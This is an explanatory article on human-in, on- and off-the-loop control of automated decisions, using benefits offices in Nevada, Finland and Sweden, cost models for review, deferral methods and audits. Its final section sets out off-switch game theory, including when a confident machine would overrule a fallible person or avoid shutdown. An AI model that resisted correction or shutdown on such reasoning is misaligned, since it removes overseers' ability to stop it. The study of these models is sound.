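# Humans in, on and off the loop of AI decisions, and the continuing supervision of what AI systems pursue

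## What it means for a human to be in, on or off the loop

"Human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human off the loop" describe how much control a person has over an automated system's decisions. With a human in the loop, each decision takes effect only after a person contributes to it, for example by approving it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default, but a person can stop or change what it does. With a human off the loop (many writers say "out of the loop"), no one can change an individual decision before it takes effect.

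Engineers and military writers used these terms well before the current generation of AI. They matter more now because organisations give AI systems work that people used to handle, such as ruling on claims, screening for fraud or writing software, and somebody has to decide what role a person should have in it. One question is whether a human check catches the errors that matter. Another is whether people who no longer review individual decisions can supervise the system as a whole and keep making sure that it pursues what the people it serves want and value. Researchers use "alignment" to mean the match between a system's real aims and what humans want and value.

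### One benefits office, three arrangements

Nevada's unemployment office has a human in the loop. A person who disagrees with a benefit decision can appeal, and a state employee acting as a referee hears all sides and writes a ruling. In *Transforming Public Service*, the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (2025) said it turned to AI because appeals were slow and staff were limited. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes a process in which the hearing takes place on Zoom and an AI supplied by Google compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law. The AI then drafts a recommended decision, which the referee verifies. No ruling goes out without the referee's sign-off, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

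Suppose the department changes one rule, so that each draft takes effect after three days unless the referee stops it. This moves her from in the loop to on the loop. She reads the same drafts on the same screen and has the same power to reject them, but if she falls ill for a week, all the drafts now become rulings without her review, whereas none would have under the old rule.

Kela, Finland's benefits agency, does something close to this with student aid, except that the student holds the veto. Its software can issue a proposed decision, which becomes final unless the student asks for a review. Who holds the veto matters because students have good reason to object to an award that is too small but little reason to object to one that is too large.

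Kela also decides many claims with its staff off the loop. Software awards child benefit and maternity grants, adjusts benefit rates when the law changes, and refuses social assistance to applicants who have sent no bank statements, provided nothing else prevents automated processing. Customers learn that the decision was automatic and how to appeal it only after it has been made. Sweden also automates decisions on a large scale. The Swedish National Audit Office (2020) counted 121 million fully automated decisions at 13 agencies, and found that automation made decisions faster and cheaper but that the documentation had shortcomings.

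Both Nordic systems differ from Nevada's. The Swedish auditors found no AI in any of those decisions, and Kela automates only matters it regards as beyond dispute, using fixed legal rules and no machine learning. Kela's experience is weak evidence that Nevada could take its referees off the loop, because an official can read fixed rules line by line, which nobody can do with a model that learned from examples.

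An office can also mix the arrangements. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation of welfare* reports that in the Swedish city of Trelleborg, people applying for financial aid for the first time met a caseworker, while software decided the monthly renewals they filed online.

### Gates, switches and timing

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define the terms precisely by asking what would happen without the person, the same test that the referee's week of illness applies informally. They think the spatial picture of standing "in" or "on" something hides more than it reveals. By their definition, a human is in the loop of a decision process if and only if the process cannot effectively produce a decision without that human's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the human can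 intervene to prevent, modify or override a decision, or to change the process itself. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

A referee who must sign off on every draft is in the loop even if they approve each one unread, because the definition concerns a person's causal role in the decision, not their attention. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the term "human oversight" for supervision by a person who is prepared for the task and can monitor the system and step in to reduce its risks substantially. A referee who approves drafts unread provides no oversight in this sense, and an attentive person with a veto may protect claimants better.

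When a person on the loop watches a sound ruling and leaves it alone, she does not change it. Her watching still has value, because she would have stopped a bad ruling. This is hard for an auditor to confirm, because on a day with no bad rulings the record is the same whether the supervisor was alert or asleep.

The labels also apply to individual decisions rather than whole machines. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is therefore in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route.

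A person's position also doesn't settle whether her judgement is independent. In another of their examples, a clinician supervises software that raises alarms about patients in intensive care. Over months of use, the software changes her sense of which patients are in danger. She can still override it, but she now judges it partly by standards she absorbed from it. Junggab Son, a computer scientist, raised a simpler worry about Nevada when he told The Nevada Independent that reviewers could trust the AI's decision too much. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias.

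Corrective control can come at three different times, and Baum and Laux give each a name:

- **Synchronous** control happens during the decision. The referee watches drafts come in and can stop one before it takes effect. What counts is whether she can act in time, however long that is, so a weekly batch review before release belongs here too.
- **Asynchronous** control happens afterwards. An official reads last month's rulings, finds a fault and has the system adjusted. The correction reaches future rulings and leaves the old ones as they were.
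- **Anticipatory** control happens in advance. The office sets limits before the system runs, for instance that software may grant claims but never refuse them, and revises those limits as it sees how they work.

Baum and Laux count all of these as ways of being on the loop, though they call synchronous control the classical case. Only synchronous control can change a decision as it is being made, so someone who can act only beforehand or afterwards is off the loop for that decision.

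A person who cannot intervene in individual decisions may still be supervising the system. In Baum and Laux's example, a car brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to step in. If a person can adjust the brake's sensitivity or trigger distance, see how it then behaves and adjust it again, she influences every future stop without intervening in any of them. She must be able to keep adjusting it, because if nobody can revisit a setting while the system is in use, Baum and Laux class it as design rather than corrective control.

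### The ten levels of automation

Long before this causal account, engineers ranked systems by how much they left to the machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. These levels became the standard scale, mostly in a wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The table paraphrases that version and adds the person's position at each level.

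| Level | What the computer does | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
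| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Off the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if the person asks | Off the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Off the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Off the loop |

Baum and Laux argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 differs in kind from the other steps, because the gate becomes a switch. If the person does nothing, the system takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

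Levels 7 to 10 differ only in what the person is told afterwards, and supervision after the fact depends on that information. An official at level 7 receives a stream of decisions to examine, but at level 10 she has nothing to examine unless she builds another way of finding out what the system did.

Critics object to rating automation on a single scale. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens themselves split automation into four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Nevada's tool does most of the gathering and analysis and proposes a choice, but the referee makes the final decision, so no single number describes the arrangement well. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting" and separates the amount of automation from the amount of human control. It argues that designers can and should aim for high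 levels of both.

The emergency brake supports that view, since it is fully automatic and a person can still control how it behaves. But using two dimensions does not remove the choice between levels 5 and 6, because a given ruling either waits for the referee or does not.

A recent interview study also rejects the single ladder. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence about AI in software engineering. They hypothesise that trouble comes from a mismatch between the authority an organisation gives an AI and the safeguards around it. Too much authority for the safeguards creates risk, and more safeguards than the authority requires create needless friction. Eighteen interviews are not enough to confirm this hypothesis.

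### Whether there is a loop at all

The word "loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and reads the temperature again, so the effect of each action informs the next. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the history of the field from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases, and places the effort to model the whole closed loop, including the human operator, in the second. Aviation researchers later wrote about the poor "out-of-the-loop" performance of operators who had lost track of what their automation was doing. The problem was already familiar by 1983, when the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described a growing class of jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do.

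The set of three terms comes from weapons policy. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report sorted weapons by whether a human must start the action (in the loop), can abort it (on the loop), or has no part in it (off the loop). "Human in the loop" has another meaning in machine learning, where the human is often an annotator who labels the examples a model is least certain about so that the model can learn from them.

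Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing*, a play on "greenwashing", that people who sell or write about AI decision systems use this vocabulary to reassure, even though what it describes is missing. In a control loop, sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to the machinery, and the results come back through the sensors. Decision systems usually lack that return path. They take in a claimant's file and produce a ruling, but nothing routinely carries the result back to where the information came from.

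Wilson and colleagues add that everyday speech makes the confusion worse. To keep a colleague "in the loop" means to keep her informed, with no expectation that she will do anything. They accept that machine learning contains real loops, since human feedback returns to the model and improves it, but those loops are for training and nobody designed them as oversight. So they recommend asking, when someone mentions a human in the loop, whether the human takes part in training or in live decisions, what effect the human is meant to have, and whether there is evidence of that effect.

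This complaint is fair about brochures, but it applies less to gates and switches, which Baum and Laux define without any return path. It also identifies a real gap in the benefits office. If the AI drafts a wrongful refusal, the referee signs it, and the claimant gives up, the office never learns of the mistake. Someone has to look for such cases, which is a different job from approving rulings.

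### One wrong ruling and a wrong objective

Approving rulings is decision-level review, in which a person checks a single decision or action before it takes effect. Looking for what the rulings have in common is part of system-level supervision, the repeated checking and correction of a system's objective, limits and overall behaviour. Baum and Laux draw a similar line between real-time oversight, which monitors individual decisions, and systemic oversight, which reviews aggregate patterns. They recommend assigning the two to different people when the person in the loop is too close to the process to judge it.

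People doing the two jobs find different faults. During testing, Nevada's tool sometimes cited the wrong state law and failed to gather information from all the documents in an appeal. The department's director told The Nevada Independent that both problems are fixed. A referee reading the file could catch either mistake, because the evidence is in the case itself.

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning model to select people for benefit-fraud investigations. Computer Weekly reports that the model disproportionately and wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and low earners, among others. An investigator who opens one woman's file may find that she did nothing wrong, but he cannot see from it that the model flags women too often, because that pattern is visible only across thousands of files. The correction came from people outside the agency who had no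 part in any individual case. Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet revealed the pattern in a joint investigation in November 2024. The country's data protection authority took up the matter in June 2025, and the agency suspended the model after the authority intervened.

A wrong objective is even harder to detect by reviewing individual cases. No office can instruct a machine to "be fair to claimants", so it sets a measurable target, which researchers call a proxy objective. Nevada tested its tool on old appeals, and its contract with Google counts a ruling as correct if state workers deem it so. This is a sensible test, but it makes agreement with the staff the tool's target. Suppose the referees had for years been too strict with people who missed a deadline. A tool that matched them perfectly would be too strict as well. Each of its rulings would look normal, and a referee with the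 same habit would approve them all, so even a review of every decision would find no errors.

Supervision of the whole system, by contrast, misses errors in individual cases. An official may know that 97 per cent of rulings are sound without knowing which claimants wrongly lost their benefits in the other 3 per cent.

### What each arrangement trades away

A human check does not automatically improve accuracy, though people tend to defend it on that ground. Nevada's contract required a success rate of 90 per cent, and the state wants the true rate to be somewhat higher. At 90 per cent, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong. If a referee catches 60 of those and mistakenly rejects 20 good drafts, 60 rulings are wrong instead of 100. If she catches only 15 and still rejects 20 good ones, 105 rulings are wrong, five more than without her check.

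Pressure to save time and money works against human review. Nevada officials said the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without it. A department spokesperson said human review would take another 10 to 30 minutes. An appeal therefore takes 15 to 35 minutes with the AI and the review, which is slower than a referee working alone on the simplest cases. All the time savings come from longer cases, for which half an hour of checking is presumably least adequate. An office that wants to save more time can shorten the review or drop it. State senator Skip Daly expects a gradual shift of that kind: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

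A gate also gives the claimant, and later a court, a named official who approved the ruling. How useful that is depends on whether the official had the time and authority to refuse. Having a gate does not determine whether the claimant is told about the AI. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, complains that Nevadans cannot opt out of the AI and might not know that it drafted their ruling, even though a human signs it. Kela has no human in the decision and tells the claimant so in the letter.

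Finally, the human's position affects when a mistake can be corrected. Someone who must approve each decision can stop a wrongful refusal before it reaches anyone, and someone with a veto can do so if she looks in time. If there is neither, the correction has to wait for an appeal or an audit. The harm caused by waiting depends on the decision. A benefits office can pay arrears, but if a car's owner lowers the brake's sensitivity after a crash, the change helps only in the next emergency.

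## The theory of when a human check is worth its cost

A human check costs something on every decision it covers, but it prevents harm only when the machine was wrong and the reviewer notices. Let e be the machine's error rate and L the loss from an error that goes through. The reviewer catches a share d of the errors, called the detection rate, and each review costs c. Reviewers also do damage by rejecting decisions that were right. Let f be the share of right decisions they reject, the false override rate, and K the cost of each such rejection. An average review then prevents a loss of e × d × L, and it pays if

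e × d × L > c + (1 − e) × f × K

Suppose a benefits office's software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. Each error costs $500 and each review $4, and reviewers override 1 per cent of the right decisions at a cost of $100 each. Without review, the 200 errors cost $100,000. Reviewing every decision costs $40,000 and the 98 false overrides cost another $9,800, so the office breaks even if reviewers catch 49.8 per cent of the errors, which prevents $49,800 of losses. If they catch 60 per cent, the office gains $10,200. If they catch 15 per cent, it loses $34,800.

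A human check that was worth its cost can stop being worth it when the machine improves. If the error rate falls to 1.5 per cent, the reviewers who catch 60 per cent of errors prevent $45,000 of losses but cost $49,850.

It also depends heavily on K, which is easy to set too low. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents: review a field if q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the probability that the machine is right and r is the probability that the field is wrong after review. This rule assigns the same cost to every remaining error, whether the machine or the reviewer made it. If the benefits office did the same, each of its 98 false overrides would cost $500, and the office would lose $29,000 by using reviewers who catch 60 per cent of errors. An override that wrongly refuses someone's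 benefit could easily do $500 of harm.

### What a review costs in practice

Four dollars is a realistic price for a short desk check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated reviews of American food-aid cases before payment, drawing on a case study from one state. Experienced caseworkers there needed less than five minutes to check the income figures in a file and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. At the paper's assumed $40 an hour for wages and benefits, those checks cost about $3.30 and $5.

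Nevada expected the review of a drafted appeal ruling to take ten to thirty minutes, which would cost about $7 to $20 at the same hourly rate. At $20 a review, the office in the example would spend $200,000 to prevent at most $100,000 of losses, so even perfect reviewers would cost more than they saved. But Nevada's contract allowed up to 10 per cent of drafts to be wrong. At that error rate, with the other figures unchanged, reviewers who catch 60 per cent of the errors would leave the office $91,000 better off.

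In banking, McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) attributes 70 to 75 per cent of the variable cost of running a customer-service agent to human oversight, and 20 to 25 per cent to tokens, the units of text that model suppliers charge for. The consultancy published this estimate without the data behind it. It also expects experts to review 10 to 20 per cent of an agent's runs in customer onboarding. If both estimates described the same process, one review would cost roughly 14 to 38 times as much as the tokens for one run, and a bank would save far more by reviewing fewer runs than by buying a cheaper model.

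Whether an AI tool is worth using under human review depends on the cost of checking its output relative to the cost of doing the work. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), a tool that copies fields from a form is worth using even if people review every output, but a tool for judgement-heavy work is not, because checking costs nearly as much as deciding. Review time also limits speed. According to Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the time experts spend reviewing limits the speed-up from GPT-5 to 3.6 times on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, and a more accurate model would face the same limit unless its work were quicker to check.

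Longer reviews catch more errors, but each added minute catches fewer than the last. Lijo borrows a formula from search theory in which an error that takes κ minutes to find on average escapes a check of V minutes with probability exp(−V/κ). If a $4 review catches 60 per cent of errors, one twice as long catches 84 per cent. The longer review would turn the $10,200 gain into a loss of $5,800.

The same model gives an error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. If an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, but 600 minutes to sort out once it has escaped, the threshold is about 0.85 per cent. When the machine's error rate is above that, a worker who knows the rate checks just enough that errors get through at 0.85 per cent, whether the machine is wrong 2 per cent of the time or 20. A more accurate machine therefore saves checking time but doesn't improve the finished work,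 until its error rate falls below the threshold and checking is no longer worthwhile.

A worker who trusts the machine too much saves time and lets more errors through. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer rather than on people. The reviewer passed a wrong figure in 22.5 per cent of briefs when told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they really did, and in none when told the true rate.

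### Choosing the cases a person sees

Reviewing a random half of the office's decisions would halve the gain or loss from reviewing them all. If the office can rank cases by risk, and the riskiest 10 per cent hold 70 per cent of the errors, reviewing only that tenth would do much better, because it would cover 70 per cent of the errors.

| Cases reviewed | Detection rate | Losses prevented | Cost of reviews | Cost of false overrides | Net result |
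|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 60% | $60,000 | $40,000 | $9,800 | +$10,200 |
| All 10,000 | 15% | $15,000 | $40,000 | $9,800 | −$34,800 |
| Riskiest 1,000 | 60% | $42,000 | $4,000 | $860 | +$37,140 |
| Riskiest 1,000 | 15% | $10,500 | $4,000 | $860 | +$5,640 |

The other 9,000 cases contain only 60 errors, and checking those cases would cost $26,940 more than it saved. Checking the riskiest cases is worthwhile even if the reviewer misses most errors, because it breaks even when she catches about 7 per cent of them.

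All of this depends on the ranking, and a system's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it ranks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study called READY in which two AI systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy. To reach the same reliability, one needed humans to review 29.6 per cent of its work and the other 39.2 per cent.

American states now have a strong reason to rank food-aid files well for review, because from October 2027 a state whose payment errors reach 6 per cent of benefits must pay part of the benefit bill. Chohlas-Wood compared a statistical risk score, which tells reviewers which files to open, with AI flags that point to a specific discrepancy. Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above the threshold, reviewers brought 19 below it using flags alone, 25 using risk scores alone and 26 using both. Where risk scores alone and the combination both succeeded,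 risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

Much of that advantage follows from the assumptions. In the simulation, checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80 per cent of the time, while searching one part of a file takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. The flags are simulated too, so the result shows how much an AI with those abilities would help. We don't yet know whether any AI has them.

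### Confidence thresholds and learning to defer

A system can also choose which cases to hand to a person instead of deciding them itself, which researchers call deferral. The simplest method is to defer whenever the system's confidence falls below a threshold. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors, the benefits office gains from reviewing any case with more than about a 1.7 per cent chance of error, so the software should defer when its confidence is below about 98.3 per cent. This works only if the confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that the software is right in about 98 per cent of the cases to which it assigns 98 per cent confidence.

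The threshold should also depend on how serious the error would be. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be dangerously warm for salmon. They weighted a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. If the reviewer is always right, the system should send a "safe" prediction for review when its chance of error exceeds 1 per cent, and a "warm" prediction when it exceeds 33 per cent.

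A rule that refers cases to a person when the machine's confidence is low ignores how well the person handles those cases. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) gives the example of a melanoma screening model that does badly on a form of the disease without pigment. The rule would send patients with that form to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting it, they are better off with the machine.

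The difference shows in the loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small. Older methods, known as rejection learning, minimise the sum over all cases of

(1 − s) × (machine's loss) + s × γ

where s is 1 if the machine hands the case over and 0 if it decides, and γ is a fixed charge for each handover. Learning to defer replaces the fixed charge with the person's own loss on that case:

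(1 − s) × (machine's loss) + s × (person's loss)

Madras and colleagues prove that the two methods can be made equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for someone who never errs. Otherwise the system has to learn where the person goes wrong, which requires a record of human decisions on cases with known answers. In their experiments deferral made the combined decisions more accurate, fairer or both, but they used other trained models in place of people.

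*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the best possible rule when all errors are equally bad: defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right about a case. The paper also shows how training the machine first, estimating the person's accuracy separately and comparing the two can fail. Suppose there are two groups of cases and an expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple model trained alone on both groups fits neither. If it learns to classify and defer at the same time, it can leave the larger group to the expert and specialise in the smaller one.

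Training a model together with its rule for deferring to a human is awkward, because the number of errors changes in jumps and learning algorithms need a measure that changes smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the model's possible answers and replace the error count with a smooth substitute. They prove that minimising this substitute leads to the best rule, at least for a model flexible enough to represent it.

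In practice, the simple threshold can still have the lowest cost. On the river task, its cost was 0.416 units a day, compared with 0.567 for a richer estimate of risk, 0.596 for full automation with a cost-adjusted threshold, and more than 1 for two versions of learning to defer. The richer estimate ranked errors slightly better but had a higher cost than the simple threshold because the 1 per cent threshold required precise risk estimates and there was little data to learn them from. Yu and colleagues tested restricted versions of learning to defer, trained on 707 examples with a simulated expert, so the result doesn't show that the method is worse in general. It does suggest that an office with few records should start with calibrated confidence.

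Yu and colleagues also point out that handing a group of cases to a person improves accuracy only if the person is right more often than the machine on those cases. In the benefits example, a person who decided the riskiest tenth of cases afresh would have to be right more than 86 per cent of the time, and one who decided the whole caseload would have to be right more than 98 per cent of the time.

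A person may also override the machine because she wants something different. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, consider an employment service in which an algorithm recommends support for job seekers and officials make the final decision. They prove that an institution can choose the wrong algorithm if it ignores how its officials will override the recommendations, even when officials can do so in only a small share of cases. The institution would count these as false overrides, although the officials may understand job seekers' needs better.

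### Shared errors, tired reviewers and delay

The detection rate is the share of the machine's errors that a reviewer catches, and her overall accuracy can be a poor guide to it. A reviewer who misjudges 198 of the office's 10,000 cases is right 98 per cent of the time. But if 98 of her mistakes fall on cases the machine got right and 100 on cases it got wrong, she catches only half of the machine's 200 errors, and the gain from full review shrinks to $200. Such overlap is likely when the reviewer and the machine read the same file. If an applicant never mentions a second job, neither can find it in the documents, and a phone call to the employer would add more than a second careful reading.

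Reviewers also have limited time. If a reviewer's performance stayed constant, the best use of a fixed number of reviews would be to start with the case that offers the largest expected saving and work down. Each review would save less than the one before, but more review would do no harm as long as the savings remained positive. U.S. Digital Response, which advises benefit offices, suggests in *Is This Working?* that they count "errors fixed per QA hour" and generally favour shallow checks of many files over deep checks of a few.

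More review can make oversight worse when reviewers tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who approves or blocks the actions of an AI agent, a system that takes many steps with tools to reach a goal. The reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the system referred 64 per cent of actions to the reviewer, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57 per cent when it referred every action.

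Turan acknowledges that the assumed fatigue produces this pattern, and the 125 test actions were deliberately hard. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) builds fatigue into the deferral rule itself, again with simulated people. Neither work establishes how quickly real reviewers tire, which experiments would have to measure, along with the detection rates people achieve.

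Delay adds a cost to every reviewed case, including those the machine got right. A delay cost of $1.02 per decision would cancel the whole gain from reviewing all 10,000 cases. Targeted review remains worthwhile up to a delay cost of about $37 per reviewed case, because the other 9,000 applicants don't wait. Queues lengthen sharply as reviewers approach full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and review times, an average of nine files are waiting or under review when the reviewer is busy 90 per cent of the time, and 99 when she is busy 99 per cent of the time. Chohlas-Wood warns that checks before payment could slow food-aid approvals and lead to burdensome requests for documents, but his simulation measures neither effect.

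### When waiting has value

Delaying an irreversible action is sometimes worthwhile because it gives someone time to find out more. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a set of old records. Deletion saves $300 if nobody needs them, but there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody does, and losing them would then cost $10,000. Deleting now has an expected value of $94, so it would pass a rule that allows any action with a positive expected value. But if a person can first check with the department that owns the records, and the day's wait costs $20, the expected value of waiting is $274.

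If a backup could restore the records for $100, deleting now would be worth $292, and the agent should go ahead. So irreversibility can justify a check on an action that is very probably fine. The benefit also depends on learning something during the wait. A reviewer who looks at the same request for a day without asking anyone about it spends the $20 for no benefit. The off-switch game, a model of whether a machine will let a person stop it, relies on the same value of learning before acting.

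High stakes justify referring more actions to a human reviewer, but fatigue limits how many a person can review well. Turan set the penalty for allowing a catastrophic action at 50 times the penalty for a needless referral. With a perfect reviewer, the policy with the lowest penalty was then to refer almost everything, which wears out a real reviewer. Backups, spending limits and other ways of making actions reversible help because fewer actions then need someone's full attention.

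### Why an office needs random audits

Every calculation so far treats the machine's error rate as known, but ordinary review doesn't reveal it. Suppose reviewers correct 120 of 10,000 decisions. The machine may have made 200 errors, of which they caught 60 per cent, or 800, of which they caught 15 per cent. The log of corrections would be the same in both cases, although 80 errors would remain in the first and 680 in the second.

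Targeted review gives an even more misleading estimate of the machine's error rate. In the riskiest tenth of the office's cases, 14 per cent of the machine's decisions are wrong, seven times the overall rate. Reviewers who check only those cases cannot tell whether the other 9,000 contain 60 errors or 600.

To find out, the office must examine a random sample of cases, including ones the system rated as safe, more thoroughly than the usual reviewer does. Comparing the results with the system's original decisions gives its error rate, and comparing them with the reviewers' decisions on the same cases gives the reviewers' detection rate and false override rate. The audits also supply the known answers needed to train a risk score or deferral rule. If it were trained only on cases that people chose to review, it could keep missing whatever they overlooked.

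American food aid already works this way. Each month states draw a random sample of households, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information. Chohlas-Wood trained his risk model on these records. But Code for America's *Common Missteps on the Road to Lower SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2026) notes that the full process takes up to two years, by which time an office may have replaced the software the audit was measuring.

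Showing that a machine is accurate enough to run without checks takes many audits. If its true error rate is q, the chance that k random audits are all clean is (1 − q)^k, which falls to 5 per cent when k is about 3/q. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below Lijo's threshold of 0.85 per cent, an office would need 352 clean audits in a row. For the benefits office's break-even of about 1.7 per cent, it would need 179. Even among the 9,000 low-risk cases, where the true error rate is 0.67 per cent, 179 random audits would all be clean only about 30 per cent of the time. An office that finds some errors needs a larger sample to show that the rate is below the threshold.

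Auditors' time is scarce too, and some kinds of decision need more of it than others. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies how to divide a budget of human judgements among many tasks to estimate an average for each. The best share for a task is proportional to the square root of its importance times its difficulty, divided by the cost of a judgement. Difficulty means the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's prediction. A task four times as difficult as an otherwise similar one should therefore get twice as many judgements.

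Nobody knows the difficulties at the start, so their method estimates them as it uses the budget. To reach the same accuracy as an equal split, it needed up to 22.7 per cent fewer judgements on synthetic data, but at most 4.5 per cent fewer on a real survey of 68 questions. An office that divides its audits equally may not lose much, unless its types of decision differ greatly in importance, difficulty or cost.

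An audit also measures errors against the auditors' own standard. If the auditors are as strict about missed deadlines as the machine is, they will not count that strictness as an error, however many cases they sample.

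## The theory of why an AI's objective needs continuing correction

An audit can show that a machine's decisions differ from what people want, but somebody then has to change the machine. A capable machine may have reasons to prevent the change, and one change may not be enough. Theorists study both problems with small mathematical models in which a machine tries to maximize some quantity, called its objective. These models show what follows from their assumptions, but they are not evidence of how any existing system behaves.

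### The off-switch game

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it cannot reach the goal if it is switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines when a machine would still leave its off switch working.

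In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's aim is to do as well as possible for her, and it has three options:

- It can act at once without giving her a say, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell her what it proposes and wait, and she then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

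A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, that is at least as much as U and at least as much as 0. The same must hold on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can expect if it decides alone, so deferring to a rational person is never worse. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

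Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person allows the action only when U is positive. The agent in the previous section gained in the same way when it checked with a department before deleting old records.

The result requires the person's choice to depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, her choice would carry no information about U, and the robot would do at least as well by deciding alone.

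### People who make mistakes

Real people sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. If the person errs with probability e in either direction, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20, or 6 − 14e. The table compares this value with the value of waiting for a more confident robot, which assigns the good outcome a probability of 0.95.

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Wait | Waiting is best if |
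|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14e | e is below about 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 − 10.5e | e is below about 0.095 |

A more confident robot defers only to people who make fewer mistakes. The first robot would defer to someone who is wrong 40 per cent of the time, but the second would overrule someone who is wrong only 10 per cent of the time. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake.

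People would sometimes want a robot not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the robot's calculation gives the same result whether or not its confidence is justified.

They also model a person who errs less often when more is at stake. She allows an action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β makes her choices more random. If β is 10, she wrongly stops the +10 action about 27 per cent of the time and wrongly allows the −20 action about 12 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth 3.4 to the first robot, which should defer, and 6.8 to the second, which should act.

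If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

σ² × r − |μ| × p

Here r is the average rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with U, and p is the chance that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the quality of her judgement. The second is the robot's expected loss if her interventions were unrelated to U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that a machine facing a fallible person will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

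Designers can't solve this by making a machine as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

### When to ask and when to oversee

The original game also assumes that the person has all the relevant information that the machine has. Suppose the machine has information showing that this is one of the good actions, while the person knows only the odds. She expects a loss of 2, so she stops an action worth 10. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a machine with private information will sometimes avoid shutdown under the best joint strategy, even if the person is perfectly rational. Better communication never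 lowers their best joint payoff, but adding a limited channel between them can make the machine defer less often. So a machine's explanations may improve results without making it defer more.

In a benefits office, the referee and the software would each have private information. The referee knows what she wants from a ruling, and the software may have evidence about the quality of its draft. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models this case as a game in which the machine decides whether to defer and the person decides whether to override.

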